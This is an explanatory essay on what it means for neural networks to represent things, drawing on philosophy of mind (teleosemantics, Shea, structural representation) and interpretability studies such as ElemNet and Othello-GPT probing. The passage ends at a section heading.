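# Functional and mechanistic accounts of representation in neural networks, and what they justify in interpreting a model

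## What does it mean to say that a neural network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output might be a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. Engineers choose the function's general form but don't write the exact rule that connects input to output. Instead, a training procedure uses examples to set the many adjustable numbers in the function.

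People who build and study neural networks often say that a network represents something, such as edges in a picture or the family that a chemical element belongs to. Sometimes they mean only that certain numbers inside the network help it produce good outputs, and sometimes they mean that the numbers correspond to facts about the world, so that a scientist could learn those facts by reading them. People easily assume the second claim once they have shown the first, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far the first supports the second.

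### Layers, weights and activations

A deep network consists of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the products, with a different set of weights for each number in the new list. It then passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If x is the input, W₁ the table of weights in the first layer, b₁ a list of constants that the layer adds to its sums, and g the nonlinear function, then

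h₁ = g(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + b₂)

and so on up to the last layer, which delivers the prediction. Without g the whole chain would collapse into a single multiplication and addition, however many layers it had.

The numbers in h₁ and h₂ are activations. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay fixed after training, so a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a lorry pass through the same weights but produce different activations. A layer with 500 activations gives each input a position in a 500-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about distances, directions and clusters in "activation space". When they say that a network represents something, they are usually referring to a pattern or a direction in this space.

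Training needs examples with known answers, and a loss, which is a formula that scores how far the predictions fall from those answers. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the loss is typically an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and constants, f_θ for the function they define, and ℓ for the penalty on a single prediction. The procedure starts from small random weights, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) grants that from a certain vantage point networks are "nothing but parametrized functions" and their learning is fitting parameters to data. He then asks what could be special about them as scientific tools.

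The loss contains inputs, answers and predictions, but no term for h₁ or h₂. Nobody specifies what the third layer should hold, so any pattern there arose because it helped lower the loss or because nothing in training worked against it.

### The word in machine learning and in philosophy

Machine learning uses the term "representation" broadly. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a representation as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They quote a well-known 2015 article in which LeCun and colleagues presented deep learning as a way of learning representations, with each layer turning the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. In an image classifier, early layers may come to work as edge detectors, while later layers respond to parts of objects. In this sense, practically every list of activations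 in a working network is a representation, so calling it one claims very little. Landau and Keren accept this usage in engineering, but they object to arguments that start from it and end with conclusions about the structure of reality.

Philosophers of mind ask for more than correlation, because a representation has to be about something and correlation alone does not make it so. The rings of a tree vary with the rainfall of past summers, but no part of the tree uses that information. Landau and Keren point out that philosophers usually count a state that tracks some feature of the world as a representation only if it also plays the right kind of role in the system. Astobiza, writing about brains, similarly requires that other parts of the organism use a pattern of neural activity to guide behaviour or drive further computation.

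The vehicle of a representation is the physical or mathematical item that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, and the target is the part of the world that a model is about. On a street map, a blue line is a vehicle, "a river runs here" is its content, and the city is the map's target. If engineers divert the river, the line keeps its content, but that content is now false and the map misrepresents the city. A theory of content therefore has to explain how a vehicle gets its content while allowing for false representations, and several leading theories do this by appealing to the vehicle's function.

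Philosophers of science tend to ask whether a whole model represents something. A scale model of a wing represents a wing, so engineers can draw conclusions about the wing by reasoning about the model, which is called surrogative inference. Whether neural networks are models in that sense is still in dispute. Substantive accounts of scientific representation specify what ties a model to its target. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) holds that generic networks do not qualify under these accounts, because practitioners skip the interpretive work that would create the tie. Deflationary accounts require, roughly, only that people can use the model to draw inferences about the target. Networks qualify more easily under deflationary accounts, but these accounts risk making surrogative inference trivial.

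### Two distinctions

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that much of the ambiguity about representation comes from conflating two conceptions of it. On the functional conception, a state represents something because of what it does in the system, such as carrying information that later steps use to succeed at a task. On the relational conception, a model represents its target because of a relation between them, such as similarity, correspondence or denotation.

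The two conceptions call for different evidence. To show that a pattern in layer 3 is a representation in the functional sense, a researcher examines how layers 4 and 5 use it and whether removing it worsens the output. This evidence all comes from the network and its task. To show that the pattern is a representation in the relational sense, meaning that it corresponds to something in the target, a researcher has to compare it with the target, which requires some knowledge of the target from outside the network. Duede accepts that networks represent their targets in the relational sense, but sees no good general reason to believe that these representations can be divided into stable local parts with meanings of their own.

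Interpreters also differ in what they want to know. Model-directed interpretation examines the inside of a network to explain how the network reaches its outputs, while world-directed interpretation does so to learn about the target. Work on large language models is often model-directed. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly regard these networks as things to explain in their own right, rather than mainly as useful tools. In materials science, *Analyzing machine learning models to accelerate generation of fundamental materials insights* (2019) takes the world-directed approach and proposes that scientists can extract fundamental knowledge faster by analysing the trained model itself.

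The distinctions can be combined in different ways. Functional evidence alone is enough for much of the work of debugging a network, but anyone who wants to learn chemistry from the network must also make some claim about correspondence, even if they don't use the word.

### ElemNet, read in two ways

An example from materials science shows how similar the two kinds of interpretation can be. *ElemNet* (Jha and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict a compound's formation enthalpy from its composition alone. Formation enthalpy, or formation energy, is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. A negative value means that formation releases energy and that the compound is more likely to exist in nature or to be easy to make (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, *XElemNet*). ElemNet's input is a list of 86 numbers, one for each chemical element in the data, giving that element's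 share of the compound. Table salt, NaCl, has 0.5 for sodium, 0.5 for chlorine and zeros elsewhere. Seventeen layers turn this list into one number, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. The input contains no information about charges, electron shells or the periodic table.

The target values in ElemNet's training data came from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for computing the properties of materials, so ElemNet's accuracy is measured against computed values. On compounds outside its training data, its average error was 0.050 eV per atom. In a harder test, Jha and colleagues removed all 561 compounds that contained both titanium and oxygen, trained ElemNet on the rest, and tested it on the removed ones. The average error rose to 0.138 eV per atom, which was still lower than the 0.198 of a random forest, an older machine-learning method, even though the random forest used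 physical features designed by experts.

To understand this success, the researchers recorded the activations in layers 1, 2 and 8, first for single elements and then for compounds that pair one atom of an alkali or alkaline earth metal (groups I and II of the periodic table) with one atom of sulphur or chlorine. They reduced each layer to its first two principal components, the two directions in activation space along which the activations vary most.

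In layer 1 the elements formed clusters that followed the groups of the periodic table. The first group was in order: hydrogen, lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium, caesium. Some departures from the table made chemical sense. For example, boron, a metalloid, was separate from aluminium, gallium and indium, which are metals in the same group. In layer 2 the groups were still visible but the ordering within them had faded, and by layer 8 the periodic trends had almost vanished.

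An input for pure sodium has a 1 in the sodium place and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying it by W₁ picks out the column of weights for sodium. Two elements therefore lie close together in layer 1 when training has given them similar columns. If sodium and potassium are also close in the many dimensions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out, swapping potassium for sodium in a compound will change little in what reaches layer 2. The training data contained no pure elements, whose formation energy is zero by definition, so these plots show the network's response to a kind of input it was not trained on.

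In layer 1, compounds like LiCl lay near compounds like MgCl, which also contain chlorine. In layer 2, they lay closer to compounds of group II metals with sulphur, such as CaS. LiCl and CaS have no elements from the same group, but the charges balance in both, unlike in MgCl. Lithium gives up one electron and chlorine takes one, while calcium gives up two and sulphur takes two. Jha and colleagues suggested that early layers hold features of single elements and later layers hold features of how elements combine.

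They offered this only as "one possible explanation", and if the later layers do encode charge balance, they do so loosely. In layer 8, the grouping by charge balance was inconsistent. BaS, for example, was far from CaS. When the researchers later screened hypothetical compounds, the network predicted that KF₆ and NaF₈ would be stable, which is unlikely given the known charges of potassium, sodium and fluorine.

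Suppose the observation is sound. A model-directed reading would then be that ElemNet encodes the group of each element in its first layer, that later layers combine this information into something like charge balance, and that this is how the network predicts enthalpies for combinations of elements it has never seen. This is a claim about a computer program, and it would be false if the later layers made no use of the clusters, however neat the clusters looked in a plot. Wang and colleagues had a similar aim when they examined a newer version of ElemNet, but they worked from its outputs. They collected its predictions for 69,445 two-element compositions, covering every possible pair of the 86 elements, and fitted a decision tree to see which elements affected the predictions most.

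A world-directed reading interprets the same plots as describing matter rather than the network. On this reading, elements in the same group resemble one another in ways that affect how much energy their compounds release, and the balance of charges affects whether a compound is stable. This claim would be false if sodium and potassium behaved differently in compounds, whatever the activations looked like.

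Here the world-directed reading is true, and chemists knew it long before there were neural networks. Jha and colleagues say they used their knowledge of materials science to infer what the network was learning. A chemist without a periodic table would have to infer the chemistry from the network's clusters instead.

The ElemNet researchers wrote that the network was "evidently able to learn a useful representation of materials", citing its prediction scores as evidence. On the functional conception, those scores partly support the claim that ElemNet represents its data in a form useful for prediction, and tests of what the later layers do with the clusters could support it further. But a representation "of materials" must also relate to something outside the program. A scientist would need more than evidence of usefulness to learn something about the world by looking inside a network.

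## What makes an internal state a representation, according to functional and mechanistic theories?

Philosophers developed the functional conception of representation mostly with animals and people in mind, and most of their theories began as attempts to fix problems in an earlier one. A rat in a maze is a good case for comparing these theories, because neuroscientists already use the idea that brain cells represent places to explain how rats navigate.

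Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mostly when the animal is in one particular spot. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* summarizes an explanation in which place cells belong to a neural map, and the brain works out the animal's current position from the distances and directions it has travelled.

In a hypothetical experiment, a plus-shaped maze has arms pointing north, east, south and west, with food at the end of the west arm. A rat has learned to reach the food when placed in any arm, facing the centre. One of its place cells, N, fires mostly in the north arm. When N fires, circuits further along in the brain make the rat turn right at the centre, which takes it to the food. A real rat relies on many cells at once, but one is enough to show where the theories differ.

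### Carrying information

On the least demanding theory, N represents the rat's position if it carries information about it. An internal state R carries information about a condition X when the two are statistically dependent, which means that learning about R changes the probability of X:

P(X | R) ≠ P(X)

Say the rat visits the four arms equally often, and N fires on 80% of visits to the north arm and 10% of visits to each of the others. N then fires on 27.5% of all visits. An observer who can't see the rat would start with a 25% probability that it is in the north arm, and on seeing N fire would raise this to 0.20/0.275, or about 73%. Mutual information measures the strength of such a dependence:

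I(X; R) = Σ P(x, r) log₂ [P(x, r) / (P(x)P(r))]

It is zero when X and R are independent. For N it is about 0.32 bits, out of the 2 bits needed to identify the arm with certainty.

Under the much stricter definition in Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is F only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes the probability that the thing is F equal to 1. N does not meet this condition. A signal that did could never be wrong, which is strange for a theory of representation, because representations are often wrong.

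Weakening the requirement doesn't help. Suppose the experimenter moves a landmark from behind the north arm to behind the east arm. N now fires when the rat is in the east arm, so the rat turns right at the centre and ends up in the north arm, where there is no food. Most people would say that N misrepresented the rat's position. But N also carries information about a wider condition, that the rat is either in the north arm or in the east arm with the landmark behind it. If N represents this wider condition, it was correct.

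Jerry Fodor pressed this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem. In a standard example, someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for people who study neural networks, explains that if the cow activates the same internal state that horses do, a theory based on mutual information seems to imply that the state means "horse, or cow at night". The same reasoning would make the cause of every apparent mistake part of what the state means, so none would count as a mistake.

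Dretske answered in 1981 that content depends on a learning period, during which a teacher makes sure that the state occurs only in response to the right things. Anything else that triggers the state later counts as an error. Fodor replied that no sharp line separates learning from later use. He also asked what would have happened if a wrong stimulus had occurred during learning. If the experimenter had moved the landmark in the first week, N would have fired in the east arm then too.

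*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same weakness with prism glasses. People who put on glasses that flip the image entering their eyes will at first reach to the left for an object on their right. Their visual system still carries as much information about the object as before, so a theory based only on information gives no reason to call this a misrepresentation.

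Carrying information is also far too common to make a state a representation, as tree rings showed. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, add that requiring a causal role doesn't solve this problem by itself. In a row of falling dominoes, the first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third, but we can explain the third tile's fall without saying that the second represents the first.

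### Functions and the possibility of error

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. Something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a heart does when it stops. Similarly, a state misrepresents when it has the function of indicating one thing but occurs in response to another. In the usual account, biological functions come from natural selection. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping blood is their function. The thumping noise did not help those animals survive, so making it is not part of a heart's function.

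Dretske moved to a theory of this type in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), in which learning takes the place of selection. A state first indicates some condition. Learning then gives the state control over a movement because it indicates that condition, and indicating it then becomes the state's function. In the maze, turning right when N fires leads to food because N indicates the north arm, and the food strengthens the connection between N and the turn. After the experimenter moves the landmark, N fires in the east arm but still has the function of indicating the north arm, so it misrepresents.

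Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a signal, the part of the system that acts on it. On her account, the content of a descriptive representation is the condition that explains why the consumer's behaviour succeeded in the past. This condition is different from the behaviour's function. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (Shea, 2022) shows the difference with red-headed finches that attack other birds at nesting holes. The function of the attack is to gain a good nest site, but the attack succeeds when the bird in the hole belongs to a passive type that gives way without a damaging fight.

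On Karen Neander's theory, what a signal represents depends on what its producer, the sensory system that generates it, has the function of responding to. Her theory and consumer-based theories disagree about a frog that shoots out its tongue at black dots on a screen. Visual cells like the frog's helped its ancestors because the small, dark, moving things they responded to were usually food. On a consumer-based theory, the cells represent food, so they misrepresent the dots. On Neander's theory, they represent something small, dark and moving, so they represent the dots correctly even though the frog gets nothing to eat. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still argue over the case.

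Calling N a representation and assigning it a function similarly doesn't yet settle what it represents. The circuits that use N have succeeded when the rat was in the north arm, but the food was also to the right on those occasions, so a consumer-based theory needs a reason to say that N represents one of these facts rather than the other. If the producer's function is to respond to the landmark, N is correct in the east arm, and the error is in how the later circuits use it.

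The speakers in the dialogue on misrepresentation apply teleosemantics to trained networks. Interpreters often look for a direction in activation space that is active if and only if a picture shows a horse. If a direction is also active for some cows at night, it will seem to represent a mixture of things. The speakers suggest that training may have optimized the direction to detect horses, in which case its response to cows is an error and not part of what it represents. Interpreters can't distinguish these possibilities by examining the trained network alone. They also have to ask what training rewarded.

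### Objections to relying on history

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object that a state's history lies outside the system that has the state, so it can't play a causal role in that system. They draw on Mark Bickhard's argument that the system must be able to detect its own errors. In their example, a person mistakes a rope for a snake. The person's representation is about snakes because the person assumes that the thing ahead could move or bite, and can find out that it can't. A rat that expects food and finds an empty arm may be able to discover such an error. They argue that an ordinary feedforward network, which passes its input through its layers once, cannot. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has correctly detected wrinkles and made no mistake by its own standards.

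One reader of the dialogue proposed a similar test, based on prediction. A "horse" activation caused by a cow is mistaken if it leads the observer to expect a horse when someone switches on a light. If the observer considers a horse and a cow equally likely, the activation may mean "horse or cow at night".

A defender of historical functions can reply that the present wiring of the rat's brain explains why this firing of N produced a right turn, but not why the rat has that wiring. Explaining that requires mentioning the food the rat found on earlier runs. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends a historical theory on these grounds. An outcome's likely future benefits can't explain why a system produces it now, but the effects of similar outcomes in the past can.

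Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment is a harder case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy walks and talks as he would, but it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, the copy's brain states have no content even though each does exactly what the matching state does in Davidson, which many people find absurd.

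Shea replies with a simpler machine, which assembles itself by chance when an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop. It rolls along a bench and stops at a location T. A random event then alters it so that it stops at T′ instead. No fact about the machine yet determines whether it has failed or started doing something new. But if T had a power source and the machine had already spent time recharging there, reaching T would have helped keep it running, so stopping at T′ would be a failure.

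The history that gives a system its functions can therefore be very short, and it can consist of learning rather than evolution. In a variant of the example, the machine's target setting changes at random until the machine happens to reach the power source, and recharging then fixes the setting. On this view, Swampman's internal states have no content at first but soon acquire it. Shea admits that the argument so far rests on the intuition that nothing counts as success or failure in a system with no history. He supports this intuition by arguing that robust behaviour, a history of beneficial effects and the use of internal states that track the environment tend to occur together in nature, and that this clustering is why representation is a useful idea.

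### The job description challenge and mechanisms

Even if teleosemantics assigns the right content to N, one could still ask why N counts as a representation at all. N fires, and the rat turns right. A light switch also connects a cause to an effect, but we wouldn't explain a lit room by saying that the switch represents a finger. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that any theory of representation has to describe the job that a state does in a system as a representation. He thought that detectors don't do such a job, because they merely respond to a condition and pass on an effect. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, separates this job description challenge from the content determination challenge, which is to explain why a state has one content rather than another.

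Maps suggest one answer. A map guides a traveller because the arrangement of its parts matches the arrangement of the places. To make this precise, match each vehicle v with a thing f(v) in the world. A structural correspondence holds when some relation V among the vehicles mirrors a relation H among those things:

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

In the plus-shaped maze, V holds between two place cells when the firing of one tends to trigger the other, and H holds between adjoining places. The centre cell is linked to all four arm cells, but the arm cells aren't directly linked to one another, so the links mirror the layout of the maze. A brain that can follow these links from north to centre to west can find a route before the rat moves, which a single detector can't do.

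Likeness is easy to find, so for a state to be a representation, its likeness to something has to play a causal role in the system. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, offer a way to describe that role. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes Stuart Glennan's definition of a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver call the parts entities and what they do activities, which run from set-up conditions to termination conditions. To explain a behaviour, a scientist breaks it down into simpler operations (decomposition) and finds the parts that perform them (localization).

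Rabiza argues that deep networks fit this pattern. In an image classifier, the set-up conditions are the input image and the trained weights, the activities are the layers' operations, and the process terminates with a probability for each class. A single neuron's activity often explains little about the network's behaviour, so researchers look for patterns of activation across many neurons and for circuits, which are parts of a network that turn one set of features into another.

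Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) combined the two ideas. On their account, structural representations are components of mechanisms, and the structural likeness between such a component and its target must be a cause of the system's success. They use "cause" in the interventionist sense, meaning that if someone changed the degree of likeness, success would change with it. An experimenter could test this in the maze by rewiring a few links between the rat's place cells so that they no longer matched the maze's layout. If the rat chose worse routes as the experimenter rewired more links, the likeness would be a cause of its success. The account also allows for error, because a brain can keep using its old map after somebody has moved the walls.

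Artiga (2026) carefully states the stronger view, which he calls structuralism. It holds that structural representations are a distinctive kind, significantly different from detectors, and that they are clear cases of representation because a system exploits a structural correspondence to do a task. Critics object that detectors can do this too. If neuron N fires faster the further the rat is from the centre, the order of its firing rates matches the order of distances, and circuits that use these rates exploit that correspondence. This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between maps and detectors, but it doesn't show that exploiting a likeness can't explain a system's success at a task.

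### Shea's conditions

Shea's own theory, varitel semantics, combines the historical functions of teleosemantics with conditions on how the system is organized now. It requires an exploitable relation between internal states and the world, internal processing of those states, and a task function that the relation helps explain. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, so both detectors and maps can count as representations.

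He defines a task function in steps. An output F of a system S is a robust outcome function if and only if S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions. A ball that reaches the bottom of a crater by constantly shaking doesn't qualify, because it isn't sensitive to any input. The inputs also have to differ in kind. Temperatures of 20°C and 20.5°C count as one kind of input, whereas a temperature and an increase in light count as two.

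When a system S produces F, F is a stabilized function if and only if at least one of three processes has systematically stabilized its production. Producing F may have contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, contributed through learning to S's disposition to produce it, or, if S is an organism, contributed directly to S's own survival. Shea limited the definition to these three processes because Larry Wright's older, broader definition of function also covered a leaking gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it.

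F is a task function of S if and only if it is a robust outcome function and is either a stabilized function or something a person intentionally designed S to produce.

The machine on the workbench shows how these pieces fit together. Let x be its distance from one end of the bench. A register r inside the machine varies with x, and a fixed value t corresponds to the location T of the power source. The machine computes

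δ = t − r

a = f(δ)

where a sets the speed of the wheels. As the machine rolls towards T, δ shrinks to zero and the wheels stop. This works from any starting point and also after somebody pushes the machine aside. The movements on different runs may have little in common except that they all end at T.

The machine succeeds partly because r correlates with its position, δ correlates with its distance from T, and subtracting r from t is a sensible way to convert position into distance. If electrical noise raises r and the machine stops short, it fails because r misrepresented its position. Shea holds that representational explanations typically explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

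Most vehicles correlate with many conditions, so he adds that the relation that fixes content must play an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. Suppose the floor of the north arm has a distinctive smell. N correlates with the smell, but that correlation helps explain the rat's success only because the smell indicates the north arm. N's correlation with the arm explains more directly why turning right leads to food, so N represents that the rat is in the north arm, and it misrepresents the rat's location when it fires in the east arm.

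Learned functions need not benefit the system in any wider sense. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and pressing the lever then becomes a task function even though it doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce. Similarly, a trained network's task functions come from what training reinforced and what the engineers designed it to do. ElemNet has the task of predicting formation enthalpies, a description that both its training and its design would support. Whether its internal states represent anything beyond the computed values it learned from is a separate question.

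### Information, usability and use

Scientists who call something a representation often mean something looser than any of these. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes at least four notions: a person's thoughts and experiences, patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest, anything that plays a certain functional role, and schemes that map a class of contents onto a class of physical configurations. In a podcast transcript published by The Transmitter (2025), Cao did not object to neuroscientists using the word for things that have little to do with mental representation, but she did object to shifting from one meaning to another and treating the result as an explanation. Another guest, the philosopher Edouard Machery, thought that neuroscientists already distinguish these uses.

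Duede's functional conception relies on another paper by Rosa Cao, *Putting Representations to Use* (2022). Baker and colleagues, including Cao, cite it for the point that when scientists say a brain has representations, they assume that those states are useful to the brain or that the brain uses them.

Their own article distinguishes three levels of thinking about representation. At Level 1, as in machine learning's broad usage, any state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for one of the system's goals or be in a usable format, preferably both. The signal leaving the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, but in a tangled form that takes much further processing to extract. Researchers often count information as usable if a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the activities, can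 read it off. At Level 3, the system must use the state, meaning that the state affects downstream processing.

N is a representation at Level 1 because its firing varies with the rat's position. It also meets Level 2, because position matters for finding food and later cells could easily read it from N. A cell that tracked the texture of the maze walls would not meet Level 2 for this task, although it might if the rat were looking for a place to climb out. Testing whether N meets Level 3 requires an intervention. If an experimenter silenced N and the rat still turned right from the north arm, then N did not guide the turn, however well a decoder could read position from it. Researchers also need to intervene to find out whether a neural network uses a representation.

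The levels also differ in how they treat error. Level 1 has no principle for identifying it. At Level 2, researchers can call a state wrong relative to the task they think the system has. If that task is finding people, a face detector is wrong when it responds to an electrical outlet. At Level 3, researchers look for the state that caused a particular failure, and sometimes find that the state was correct but a later part of the system misused it. For example, someone wearing prism glasses may have good information about where an object is and still reach to the wrong side.

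Baker and colleagues insist that a higher level is not a better one. Level 3 leaves out information that the system has stored but can't yet use, such as a phrase memorized in a language the person doesn't understand. Evidence that a system uses a state also doesn't establish what the state represents, or whether it represents anything. A stroke can disrupt a frog's hunting without representing anything, and scientists still disagree about what the cells that control the hunting represent, decades after finding them.

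Use also requires a user, which may be the whole animal, a part of its brain, or someone or something outside the animal. The content of a representation can change with its user. Baker and colleagues give the example of an authentication system that identifies people by their brain activity and ignores whatever that activity represents in the brain. A chemist who studies the clusters in ElemNet is also an outside user. Sodium's position in those clusters may serve as evidence about chemistry for the chemist but not for the layers that process it.

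### Representation as a tool for building models

Deflationary theorists doubt that representations have a special property for these theories to define. Frances Egan argues that the core of a computational theory is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. In her view, saying that the mechanism's states are about edges or places is a gloss that helps scientists connect the computation to the ability they want to explain.

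Richmond argues that talk of representation lets neuroscientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Engineers who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would probably describe its circuits in terms of 1s, 0s and logical operations, because the structure of logic is a good model of how the circuits affect one another. Similarly, researchers have used an irregularity in the moon's motion to model a pin-and-slot part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears that tracked the sky. Richmond suggests that we also use the environment to model the brain, which reverses the familiar idea that the brain models the environment. For example, when neuroscientists say that the hippocampus represents places, they are using facts about paths and distances to model the causes of a rat's behaviour.

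He points out that this can't be a definition of representation, because one rat's hippocampus would be an excellent model of another's, yet neither represents the other. Choosing between possible contents becomes an ordinary choice between models. For example, place cell activity correlates with an animal's actual location and also with the direction in which it is about to turn, but the second correlation exists only because animals tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn. That gives researchers good reason to model the activity in terms of actual location. Misrepresentations are cases that a modeller can set aside to keep the model simple, or study closely if they reveal something about the underlying causes.

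| Theory | What N must do to represent | What fixes its content | How N can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information theories | Depend statistically on a condition | Any condition it depends on | It can't, unless a learning period sets a standard |
| Dretske in 1988 | Control the turn because it indicated a condition | The condition it indicated during learning | It fires without that condition |
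| Millikan | Guide a consumer that has a function | The condition that explains the consumer's past successes | It fires without that condition |
| Neander | Come from a system with the function of responding to something | What the producing system has the function of responding to | Something else sets it off |
| Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya | Stand for a hidden structure that the rat infers | The properties the rat assumes the structure has | The rat can find that those properties are missing |
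| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Belong to a map whose likeness to the maze causes success | The place that matches N's position on the map | The map differs from the maze |
| Shea | Take part in processing that performs a task function | The relation that explains performance most directly | It fires when the condition is absent |
| Richmond | Nothing in particular | The most useful model of the rat's behaviour | The modeller treats the case as a deviation |

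Realists reply that the usefulness of describing systems in terms of representations needs explaining. Shea argues that a purely neural description of a behaviour would leave out why this pattern of activity produces behaviour suited to these surroundings. His bench machine makes many different movements that all end at the power source, and a list of voltages and wheel speeds would not show what they have in common. On his view, the relation between r and the machine's position explained its success before anyone tried to model it.

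Richmond doesn't deny any of those causes, and he rejects the label "anti-realist". He holds that representational explanations succeed only when the causal models they produce are accurate. Baker and colleagues conclude that the question of what really is a representation matters much less once researchers recognize several legitimate notions, although one can still ask whether a brain has the structure that a given theory attributes to it. The remaining dispute is mostly about error, and experimenters would run much the same tests on the rat whichever side they took. Shea holds that the rat's history determines whether N was wrong in the east arm, while Richmond holds that the answer depends partly on what the modeller wants to explain.

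Under both theories, researchers use knowledge of the world to interpret an internal state. Richmond's modellers start with a structure they know from the environment and project it onto the brain. A researcher who applies Shea's conditions has to know which condition in the maze made turning right lead to food before concluding that N represents it. This matters for anyone hoping to learn about the world from inside a network, because world-directed interpretation starts with the internal state and tries to infer a fact that nobody yet knows.

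## How can one show that a network uses a representation to make its predictions?

Testing whether a neural network uses a representation is easier than testing whether a rat uses a place cell, which requires silencing the cell in a living brain. Researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them, and run the same input again. Claims about what a network uses are therefore testable, and most of the disagreement is about which tests are good enough.

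The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in a 2023 article, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them as conditions on a vehicle R, a property P and a task:

1. R carries information about P.
2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
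3. R can misrepresent P.

Researchers have a test for each. To check the first, they train a small model, called a probe, to predict P from the network's activations. To check the second, they remove (ablate) R and see whether the network does worse. To check the third, they set R to a false value and see whether the network makes the mistake that this value would lead to.

The motivation for Harding's third criterion is the same as for Shea's theory, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this criterion and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success at a particular task. It also objects that defining representation relative to a task makes claims about a network's representations less general. It grants that this isn't a serious problem given Harding's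 practical aims. Even if the definition doesn't refer to a task, an experiment has to measure some output, so its result will concern a task.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the best-known test case, which slightly predates Harding's article, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*). Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole position, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

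The network, Othello-GPT, is a small version of the GPT networks that predict the next word in text. It has 8 layers, with 512 activations for each move at each layer. It takes a list of moves and predicts the next one. Each move is one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They then measured how often the network's top prediction was an illegal move. The error rate was 0.01% for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

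They next trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white from the activations of a single layer. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations and outputs the state with the highest score. A non-linear probe is a small network with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
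|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for about 47% of tiles. Probes on the untrained network easily do better, because random weights still pass on some information about earlier moves. A low error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for an untrained network. The two rates differed little for linear probes, and Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board in the network was non-linear.

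Given enough examples, a non-linear probe might learn to compute a property that the network never computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well is memorizing. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. The untrained Othello-GPT provides a similar check. On that network, a non-linear probe with the same capacity got a quarter of the tiles wrong, so the probe's capacity alone doesn't explain the 1.7% error rate on the trained network.

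Comparisons with untrained networks are also useful for evaluating sparse autoencoders. These break each activation pattern into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers try to give each feature a meaning. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues gave random weights to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and applied sparse autoencoders to them. The features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A feature's apparent meaning is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, and even weaker evidence that the network uses it to make predictions.

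### Information that nothing uses

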